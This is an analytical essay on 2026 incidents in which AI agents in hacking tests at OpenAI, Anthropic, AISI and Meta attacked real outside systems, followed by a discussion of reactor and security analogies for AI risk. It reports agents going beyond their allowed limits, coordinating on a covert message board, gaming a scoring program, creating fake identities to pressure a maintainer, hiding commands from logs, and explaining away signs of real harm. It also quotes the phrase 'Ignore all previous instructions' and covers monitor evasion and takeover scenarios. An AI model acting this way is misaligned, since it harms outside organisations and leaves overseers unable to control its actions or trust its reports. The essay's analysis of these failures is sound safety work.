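In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, disclosed that agents in one of its tests had tried to trick real people into running malicious code. People at organisations that specialise in AI safety made serious mistakes, as premise 1 predicts, but these incidents are a hard case for the argument from human error because the models also did harmful things that nobody had told them to do.

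All the tests measured hacking ability. In a typical test, the agent has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. Testers switch off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, to find out what the model could do without them. With the filters off, only the limits of the test environment and the model's own restraint protect people outside the test.

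### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection in these tests. They could install software through a service inside the company's network, which went online to fetch it, and they all used the same login for that service. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May the company accidentally gave an agent in training a task that required files from the internet. The agent tried to get online through the software service and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work alone were now communicating. By 26 May some had reached the internet through the service.

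Staff then had several chances to prevent what followed:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the next incident, in July, did not know about the board.
- On 27 June, a day after agents had taken administrator control of the software service, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
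- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, responders found the serious compromise that had begun on 26 June. They took the service offline, rebuilt it without the shared login and blocked the flaw that the agents had used.
- On 7 July, the company resumed its hacking tests.

Just after midnight UTC that night, agents got back online through a previously unknown flaw. They soon set up a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally exposed. Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models and data. From 11 to 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems, ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied private data and code. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

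Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's staff did not investigate the agents' activity until another internal alert on 19 July, and they linked that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. By then agents had also taken control of a group of OpenAI's research computers and read 956 stored passwords and keys. These included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the same break-in might also have let the agents disable the monitoring.

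The advice of 27 June looks reckless in hindsight, but the company had told the agents to hack, and the alert showed them doing so. Many of the on-call staff's colleagues would probably have made the same judgement. The organisational failure is harder to excuse. At least two groups of employees had seen the message board before 5 July, yet the leaders in charge of the response didn't know it existed. Engineers' warnings before Three Mile Island failed to reach the operators in much the same way.

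The restart on 7 July had a different weakness. Responders had fixed the flaw the agents used, but the agents still had a reason to look for another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not yet understand what the message board and internet access meant for containing its models.

Because staff missed the warning in May, the unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack may also have learned worse behavior. It was in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings and for using improvised ways to communicate. If staff had acted on the warning, they could have closed the route to the internet and stopped training from reinforcing its use.

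### Tasks that no model had solved

The test behind the attack, ExploitGym, gives an agent a known software vulnerability and asks it to exploit that vulnerability to get the flag. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

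Many of the 198 tasks may be impossible, because not every vulnerability allows a break-in. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent are impossible, while OpenAI's figure is 22 percent. Both figures could be right if models sometimes got the correct flag by a method the designers didn't intend. Either way, the impossible tasks were a latent condition. A weaker model would have failed them and stopped, but OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent.

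Impossible tasks were probably only part of the cause. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. An agent with an impossible task presumably tends to use more of its time, so some of the apparent effect of impossible tasks could come from longer runs.

Two investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some assigned work to others. When an agent had little time left, others sometimes persuaded it to take risks that would ruin its own chances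 at the test.

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions online, but METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to fool the scoring program. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that the program would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

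METR also found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Their instructions told them to use only the specified vulnerability. A few refused, and one wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical", but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part. This is strong evidence that the incident was not a simple misunderstanding by the models.

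The investigation had important limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, and METR did not assess the company's safeguards or its response. The three investigators could not read some 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR warns that the model may have described the agents too charitably and could have misled the investigators without their noticing.

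### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic began to search its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them. All six runs used exercises from Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither had noticed.

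In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not get into its fictional target. It found a real company with the same name online and attacked that instead, reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the site removed it about an hour later, and the model used a login leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

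Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the chance of a break-in varied from run to run because the runs covered many models and exercises. The danger was concentrated in runs where the connection was open and the agent was stuck. If there were only 600 such runs, the rate among them would be 1 in 100, and the other 140,000 or so would be almost no help in estimating it. Four of the six runs also came from one exercise with the same clash of names, so they are closer to one accident than to four.

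The count was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

A small testing error contributed to the fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to give up, but the command to stop did not work because the testers had set up the exercise incorrectly. The model tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to get the flag and eventually broke into an outside organisation's machine.

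### Anthropic's revised explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the model during a test. On this view, Claude attacked real systems mainly because it had been misinformed. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed both its own operations and the models. In a later, much longer assessment, Anthropic withdrew the July reading, which had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

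That assessment found two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. The model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and it was willing to continue even when this could cause harm. As with Chernobyl's two official reports, the second explanation moved some of the blame from the people in charge to the machine.

The strongest evidence comes from the Mythos 5 incident. Researchers gave fresh copies of the model the computer output it had received during the attack, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79 percent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1 percent of its steps.

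The researchers also replayed the attack from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model said its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still took the harmful next steps in about 45 percent, as often as before. If a false belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have made more difference. But belief did matter somewhat, because the model always abandoned its original route when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet.

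By contrast, when researchers interrupted replays to question Opus 4.7, it usually said that the company was real but that it had permission to attack. Adding a notice that prohibited access cut the share of replays in which it interacted with the company's site from about 69 to 23 percent, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. One more sentence in this model's instructions might therefore have prevented the incident.

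In July, the research model's behavior seemed encouraging because it was the newest of the three models and the only one to stop by itself. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which it had stopped, the model stopped only about one time in 18. The original outcome may have been lucky, although replays are imperfect because another AI model has to simulate the computers' responses.

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to compare its models. In an exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The researchers designed the exercise to provoke this behaviour, so neither figure predicts how often it would occur in ordinary use. The newer models also did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.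 On the real internet, they might behave better or might explain away the evidence that it was real, as Mythos 5 did. The drop between models is more informative than either percentage, and it suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour. Anthropic could not find a single cause for it.

METR will also investigate Anthropic's incidents. The agreement runs for at least eight weeks and lets METR question employees and see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which is broader access than it had at OpenAI.

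### AISI's test and Meta's disclosure

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, leaving the internet connection open on purpose. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence that the agents caused real harm.

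AISI emphasises that the agents used access the testers had given them and did not escape from a sandbox. The institute had judged that access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not review the judgement quickly enough as models improved. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the exercise seem impossible to solve without breaking the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly, so fixing the faulty tasks would not have been enough to prevent this.

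By these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3 percent. The rate for Mythos 5 is almost 5,000 times Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500. Part of the gap exists because AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, but most of it probably comes from the test conditions. The gap shows that a rate from one set of tests is a poor guide to the rate in another.

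AISI also reacted much faster than OpenAI. Its monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, which went unnoticed because nobody was watching the test as it ran.

Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. The News reported that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular was also Anthropic's partner, so two competing developers depended on the same supplier to keep their agents offline. A fault at such a supplier can become a common-cause failure for the whole industry.

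### Sorting the causes

Each incident had causes of three kinds:

| Organisation | Human error | Organisational weakness | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June | Warnings did not reach the leaders who needed them, and the company did not monitor the models' reasoning in these tests | Agents found unknown flaws, shared them and knowingly went out of bounds |
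| Anthropic | Staff and the testing partner misunderstood each other about internet access | Nobody checked the connection beforehand or watched the runs closely | Claude explained away evidence or assumed that it had permission |
| AISI | Testers gave faulty instructions in some runs | The institute kept a policy that suited weaker models | Agents deceived people to complete a task |
| Meta | The testing partner misconfigured the internet access | Meta depended on an outside company's settings | The model attacked another company's service |

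Anthropic's and Meta's incidents would almost certainly not have happened without the misconfigurations, so human error was a necessary cause of both. AISI's open connection was a mistake in James Reason's sense (a flawed plan) rather than a slip (a flawed execution), so carrying out the plan better would not have helped.

OpenAI's case fits premise 1 least well, because its agents got out through flaws that nobody at the company knew about. Programmers at the firm that made the software service had presumably made errors, but OpenAI's staff broke no rule by leaving those flaws unfixed. Their errors came later, when they had evidence of what the agents were doing and let the tests go on.

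All these errors would have been harmless if the models had left other people's computers alone. That is a good reason to work on the models, but nobody yet knows how to train one to do this reliably. People also shape a model's behaviour. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises it was using to train its models, for problems such as impossible tasks and ways to cheat. In some other cases, its reviewers dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. The company suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents.

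### What each safeguard would have changed

All three developers ran these tests without safeguards that they had for the models they sell. Most of the following estimates come from the developers themselves, which tested their safeguards after learning what had happened.

| Safeguard | Likely effect | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Check before each run that the agent is offline | Prevents Anthropic's and Meta's incidents | OpenAI's agents used unknown flaws, and AISI had chosen to allow access |
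| Add a second, independent barrier to the internet | Forces OpenAI's agents to defeat two barriers instead of one | The agents were good at finding flaws |
| State what is off limits | Stops Opus 4.7 in replays | OpenAI's agents ignored their instructions |
| Make sure the task is possible and the agent can give up | Removes a main motive at OpenAI and probably prevents Anthropic's fourth incident | Some of AISI's agents misbehaved on a task they could have solved |
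| Monitor the model's written reasoning | Alerts OpenAI more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face | Anthropic's monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |
| Use the filters that customers' models have | Blocks Anthropic's three main incidents | The test no longer measures the model's full hacking ability |
| Pause whenever staff can't quickly rule out danger | Probably stops OpenAI's test on 27 June | Staff have to follow the rule even when alarms are frequent |

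Telling a model its limits takes little effort, but the effect can wear off. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 in replays to stay within its task, it stopped at once 90 percent of the time, but only 40 percent of the time if the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false. It also asks them to check that the sandbox is sealed and the task is solvable, and to monitor every run live.

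OpenAI has put much effort into monitoring its models' reasoning. This would have worked well in July because its agents wrote openly about attacking another company. Anthropic's similar monitor would have failed on Mythos 5 because the monitor, itself an AI model, accepted the model's reasoning that nothing in the environment was real. The same false conclusion would have caused both the model's restraint and the safeguard meant to back it up to fail. A monitor that looks at network traffic can detect a connection to the outside world whatever the model says about it.

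METR's findings give another reason for caution about records that agents can access. Agents at OpenAI developed ways to make one command look like another in the logs, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small tests of this. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not human investigators, and they did not alter their written reasoning, though a future model might.

OpenAI's new rule for pausing addresses its human errors more directly than its other fixes do. After the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff would now have to show that a test was safe to keep it running, whereas on 27 June they could let it run because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. NASA should have required the same proof of safety before it launched *Challenger*. OpenAI is also building tools to stop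 a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

Both developers accepted disruption to their work. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models until testers had adopted its new practices. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding live monitoring. These measures respond to past incidents, but several, such as live monitoring, could also catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

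### Why the damage stayed small

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, even though human error, organisational weakness and model misbehaviour occurred together. This was partly because the agents were only trying to pass a test. Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing anything beyond its assigned exercise. The systems the agents broke into held private data and code, and none controlled a power station or a water supply. The agents did not have enough power to do enormous harm, which Premise 5 requires.

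But the organisations had not planned most of what limited the damage. In AISI's worst case, limiting the damage depended on one volunteer or employee of a software project refusing suspicious code. The two companies Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. Hugging Face staff locked the agents out on 13 July, but the attack had mostly subsided by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven main coordinators METR identified were gone. METR does not know why. OpenAI did not discover the attack for another eight days.

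## How far AI resembles a reactor or a computer network

The 2026 incidents were too few and too mild to show how an AI catastrophe would unfold, so people arguing about one still take much of their evidence from older fields. Premise 6 is that reactors and computer networks bear out the argument from human error, and that AI is like them. The premise depends on whether AI is like a reactor in the respects that made reactors fail.

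### What makes an analogy strong

Someone who argues from analogy infers that two things alike in some ways are also alike in another. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

A longer list of similarities would not have saved Reid's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that some similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion and others count against it. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so there might also be life on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold is an obstacle to life, so the microbes are better evidence for life on Mars in that warmer period.

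In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that in an acceptable analogy, the features the two cases share must be causally connected to the result, and the cases must not differ in anything essential. Physicists learned a lot about heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid, but the theory of fluid flow assumes that the amount of fluid stays the same. Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

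Paul Bartha's 2010 version is more flexible. It requires a clear connection between the shared features and the result in the familiar case, and no critical difference in the new case that would break this connection. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion.

At Chernobyl, steam strengthened the reaction faster than the control rods could stop it, and the operators could not easily see the danger. Anyone who predicts an AI Chernobyl should therefore identify something in an AI system that gets worse by itself, faster than people can stop it, and out of their sight. The attack on an energy system that Hinton describes would qualify if the AI found new ways into the grid faster than engineers closed the old ones. The expense of both technologies and the fear they cause do not strengthen the analogy.

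An analogy can also justify investigating an idea without making it probable. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted electricity, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." The warnings about AI are harder to test by experiment, because nobody wants to risk causing a catastrophe to find out whether they are right.

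### Six features compared

| Feature | Reactor | Computer network | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people know the underlying science? | Yes, engineers can calculate when a chain reaction will run away | Mostly, since programmers can read the code, but nobody can follow every interaction | Partly, since developers know how training works but can't predict all the behaviour it produces |
| Does the design stay fixed? | Largely, for decades | No, owners constantly patch and replace parts | No, developers release new models every few months |
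| Does anything intelligent look for errors? | Rarely, apart from saboteurs | Yes, attackers do | Yes, attackers do, and so do some models |
| How fast does a failure spread? | Within seconds in the core and days outside it, mostly across one region | Within minutes, worldwide | Within minutes, worldwide, if the system is online |
| Can people undo it? | Not once the core has melted | Often, from backups, but they can't get stolen data back | Often, so far, but perhaps not if the system resists correction |
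| Can people learn from the first failure? | Yes | Yes, and from thousands of later ones | Yes, so far, but not if the failure kills everyone |

Speed and reversibility, which are parts of what Perrow called coupling, depend mostly on what people connect an AI system to. The other differences are harder to remove, and three of them matter most.

Adler (2025), in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nuclear scientists know exactly how fast neutrons must multiply for a reaction to grow out of control, while nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI. Knowing the threshold lets reactor operators set an alarm below it. Scientific knowledge does not prevent error, since the RBMK's design documents gave the wrong sign for the effect of steam. But AI developers can make that kind of mistake and also run into dangers that no expert could have warned them about. On this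 point AI is probably worse than a reactor, which supports the pessimists' case.

An intelligent opponent makes small flaws much more dangerous. Suppose one input in 10,000 makes a system fail. Someone who tries 100 ordinary inputs has about a 1 percent chance of hitting the flaw. An attacker whose program tries 50,000 has a 99 percent chance, and can then use the flaw again at will. Hardly anyone was searching for such flaws in reactors while their safety record accumulated. Networks are the better comparison if people attack an AI system, or if the system itself looks for ways around its safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did.

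Nuclear power and cybersecurity are most encouraging as examples of people learning from failure. After Three Mile Island, reactor makers and regulators studied what had gone wrong and changed the reactors. People could do the same after an AI accident the size of Chernobyl. But if an AI accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it, and no reactor or network has failed on that scale. The analogy is therefore much better evidence about AI accidents comparable to industrial disasters than about human extinction.

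### The case from probes, reactors and security

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known pessimistic use of these comparisons in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is about superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humanity collectively. Its tenth chapter is about how hard it would be to get useful work from such a system reliably and without a catastrophe, as the chapter's online introduction, *A Cursed Problem*, describes the task.

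Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would combine the difficulties of three kinds of engineering. The builders of a space probe can't reach it after launch, and they can only approximate the conditions it will meet. Reactor engineers have to control a process that feeds on itself, moves faster than people can react and leaves a thin margin for error. Security engineers face opponents who search for the rare case nobody planned for.

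Their central point is about the gap between the time before an AI system is able to kill everyone and the time after. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Developers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone.
2. The methods must then work on AI that is strong enough to do so, in conditions nobody has tested.
3. Engineers who understood their machines far better have often failed in new conditions.
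4. If the AI developers fail, nobody will get a second try.

They conclude that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. According to Adler, they expect that people could solve the problem by trial and error, as with flight, if people could survive the errors. NASA could pay for another attempt after it lost the Mars Polar Lander, but safety methods for superintelligence, in the book's words, "need to work after the gap, on the first try".

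In this argument, human error is mainly what James Reason calls a mistake, meaning a flawed plan. Two engineers who check each other's work won't catch the flaw if both learned the same wrong theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with many of their critics that AI is unlike anything before it. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, an online supplement to their book, says the analogies "only apply in narrow ways". It lists ten ways in which superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. For example, nuclear weapons don't make plans or improve themselves, and a laboratory that builds one can't deploy 100,000 copies a week later. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider nuclear power plants far simpler to manage than AI smarter than people.

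The argument is essentially that if people struggled with reactors, they will do worse with something harder. This works only if the important differences all make AI harder to manage, but some make it easier. Anthropic replayed its models' misbehaviour many times with small changes, which no investigator could do with Chernobyl's reactor. Developers can also stop a training run and go back to a saved copy. The supplement itself says that people could in principle have a lot of control over how an AI system thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. It adds that nobody is anywhere near understanding AI well enough to use that control.

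### What the book's critics object to

The analogy depends mostly on the third step, which is weaker than it looks because engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt. The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, started up safely in 1942, and in 2012 NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars with a system of cables and rockets that nobody had used on another planet. A list of famous failures shows that first attempts can fail, but not how often they do. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that both teams understood the relevant physics. That is a good answer, but it makes their case depend on how poorly people understand AI, with the probes and reactors serving only as illustrations.

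Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to the book's method. They expected a book with such a title to offer evidence, but found vague theoretical arguments illustrated with long parables and analogies. They have an interest in the dispute because they founded a company that aims to automate work, and they say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

An argument about an event that has never happened can't rest on past cases, but people can already test parts of the argument, such as how well good behaviour carries over from one setting to another. The 2026 evidence on this point is worrying. Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often in AISI's test than Anthropic's own records would have led one to expect, and reminders to stay within its task soon lost their effect. These results don't show what a superintelligence would do, but they do show that developers can't yet assume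 that behaviour in one test predicts behaviour in another.

Another criticism is that the gap may not be sudden. The review *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to reason from an older picture in which AI becomes vastly more capable almost at once. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can test their methods on models almost as capable as the dangerous one. A weak AI might also attempt a takeover and fail, which would alert everyone.

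A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* answers this objection. An AI with only a 10 percent chance of success might try to take over early because it expects stronger rivals later. But an AI that could take over with 95 percent confidence would still be in a new situation, where its behaviour would be untested.

Such warnings could also be dangerous. If three AI systems tried to take over, with 10, 20 and 30 percent chances of success, the probability that all three failed would be about 50 percent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). Gradual progress helps most if developers learn from failures like those of 2026, which were much milder than an attempted takeover.

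One could also try to detect a misaligned system early and switch it off. Adler relays the objection that the detector would then have to work the first time. He is torn, because it seems to him that some arrangement should make the whole more robust. Several detectors need not each be perfect if they fail for different reasons, but a model clever enough to recognise what they are designed to detect could defeat them all at once.

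The dispute is partly about how much harm an escaped AI could do. Adler quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who fully expects an AI system to escape a laboratory, spread across the internet like a virus and do significant damage. Lee doubts it could cause extinction, in part because he doubts that great intelligence makes so much difference. Someone can therefore accept nearly everything Yudkowsky and Soares take from computer security and still reject their conclusion.

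### The security mindset

Bruce Schneier uses the term "security mindset" for the habit of asking how to make something fail, whereas engineers usually ask how to make it work. His example is a liquid containing a code that identifies its owner, which people paint on their valuables. Schneier's first thought was to paint it on somebody else's valuables and call the police.

Yudkowsky has long urged AI researchers to adopt the security mindset, even when no human attacker is involved. Training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, which may not be what the developers wanted. A researcher with this mindset tries to identify other behaviors that would score well before training produces them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool a scoring program are an example of what such a researcher would worry about.

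A security tester with more than 20 years' experience gives a practical version of the argument in *Security Mindset* (2022). One client's web pages had the same flaw every year because the client kept filtering out the specific attack in the last report instead of fixing the cause. The tester eventually found ways to prevent programmers from introducing about 80 percent of web vulnerabilities, but only after the industry had seen many examples. AI developers may not get those examples, since the first real failure could be fatal. Companies also recover from breaches too easily to take them seriously. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data thefts in history, and its share price soon recovered.

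Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, draw six lessons from cybersecurity for AI. One of the co-authors is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. The lessons mainly concern the extra training that teaches a finished language model to refuse harmful requests:

- **Commands and data need a boundary.** Intruders take over computers by getting the machine to run their data as code. A language model similarly receives its developer's instructions and the user's text in one stream.
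- **Defenders lose if attacks are cheaper.** Hobbyists can write a new prompt that gets around a model's training, while developers need considerable effort to block it.
- **Security added late leaves gaps.** The internet's designers did not plan for dishonest networks, and developers teach a model to refuse only after it has learned nearly everything else.
- **Participants may game a shared goal.** A dishonest network operator can advertise a false short cut to attract other people's traffic, much as a model can find a way to score well without doing the task.
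- **Good behaviour in a test proves little.** Some malicious software looks for signs of an analyst's test machine, such as a small hard drive, and does nothing harmful there.
- **Catastrophic risks call for proof.** Where a failure would be unacceptable, engineers should show mathematically that the system meets its specification.

The strongest comparison is the mixing of commands and data, which causes security flaws in both fields. For 22 months, users could override a developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". Williams-King and colleagues note that decades of attempts to secure C and C++ had little success, and that the best solution is to avoid those languages or prove the code correct. Google's Android team switched languages for new code, and its memory-safety flaws fell sharply, which gives this pessimistic analogy an optimistic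 side. But language models are useful because they work in ordinary language, and nobody has found an equally good substitute for it.

The comparison with malicious software is weaker, because people who write malware try to hide what it does, and a model that behaves well in tests may not be hiding anything. In 2026 Mythos 5 did the opposite of hiding when it attacked real systems after reasoning that they were part of a simulation. Its behavior still showed that tests can mislead, but the cause was a mistaken belief rather than concealment.

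As for proof, Williams-King and colleagues cite NASA, which spends about $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines to keep it to 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, or about four bugs in all. At the usual professional rate of 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, the same program would have 6,000 to 20,000. But NASA's engineers can read each line and say what it should do. Nobody can do this for the numbers inside a model, so the NASA example shows what a safe AI design would need but doesn't provide one.

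### Whether training has an opponent

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 percent, rejects the comparison with security altogether in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that machine learning is a strange field of its own, and that intuitions from rockets or encryption are misleading. Engineers can often swap neighbouring layers of a neural network, or make it much larger, and it keeps working or even improves. By contrast, a rocket with a fuel tank twice the intended size explodes, and swapping two steps of an encryption method usually produces nonsense or opens a serious security hole.

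This is good evidence that models tolerate some kinds of careless engineering, but weaker evidence that they tolerate a badly chosen goal. When somebody at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward, training continued smoothly and produced a fluent model that wrote sexually explicit text. A machine that keeps working after a mistake can hide the mistake, as Bainbridge's automatic controllers did.

Pope's second and more important objection is that a security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But a training method that gives an AI system good values 99 percent of the time is close to a full solution, because the laws that govern training don't change in response. Pope accepts that users attack finished models and that a badly misaligned AI would be an opponent. He wants developers to avoid creating such an AI, and doubts that they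 could build anything to contain it.

Whether a method that works 99 percent of the time is good enough depends on how often developers use it. If they use it to train 50 models that are each powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one model is misaligned is about 40 percent. Testing might catch a misaligned model before its release, but developers would then be testing an adversary, which Pope hoped to avoid.

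Pope is right that the training program has no wish to trick anyone, but it searches for whatever scores well, and that may be a system that looks for loopholes. The boundary between a neutral process and a hostile product is also less clear than in 2023, because developers now train agents by letting them act for long periods. OpenAI's training, for instance, rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings. Security engineers' advice therefore applies to the computers used for training as well as to the finished product.

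### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the older fields give reason for confidence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to take decades, because people and organisations change slowly. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

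Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power, not nuclear weapons, is the right analogy for AI accidents. Countries raced to build the weapons, but they did not race to run reactors carelessly. A reactor accident mostly hurts the country that allows it, and the public's reaction to accidents held the industry back in many places. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no obvious reason for countries to compete by neglecting AI safety.

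By Bartha's test, this analogy works only if AI accidents also hurt mainly those who cause them. Some do, as when an agent deletes its user's files. But OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and CrowdStrike's faulty update grounded flights in countries that had no say over the company's testing. Even reactors are an imperfect example, since Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe. The analogy is much less reassuring where the harm falls on outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point for companies, and say regulation must make them bear the costs of poor safety.

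Narayanan and Kapoor borrow least privilege from computer security, automatic cut-offs from safety engineering and reversible actions from research on how people use computers. They argue that such methods can control AI without solving the whole alignment problem. Williams-King and colleagues point to computer security's history of failed patches, while Narayanan and Kapoor find a useful tool in it. Both can be right, because limiting a program's access works even if nobody has found all its flaws.

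They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth until further measurements ruled out an impact. They doubt the risk partly because organisations try a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot told to quickly fetch paperclips from a shop stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it control of anything important.

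The events of 2026 partly support this view. The models failed in tests, the companies paused some of their work, and Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the incidents. This looks like the ordinary engineering that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But their view also assumes that people decide how much access a system gets, and OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them, while Anthropic's agents had access by mistake. A system's good record on small tasks offers little protection if it can reach large ones without permission.

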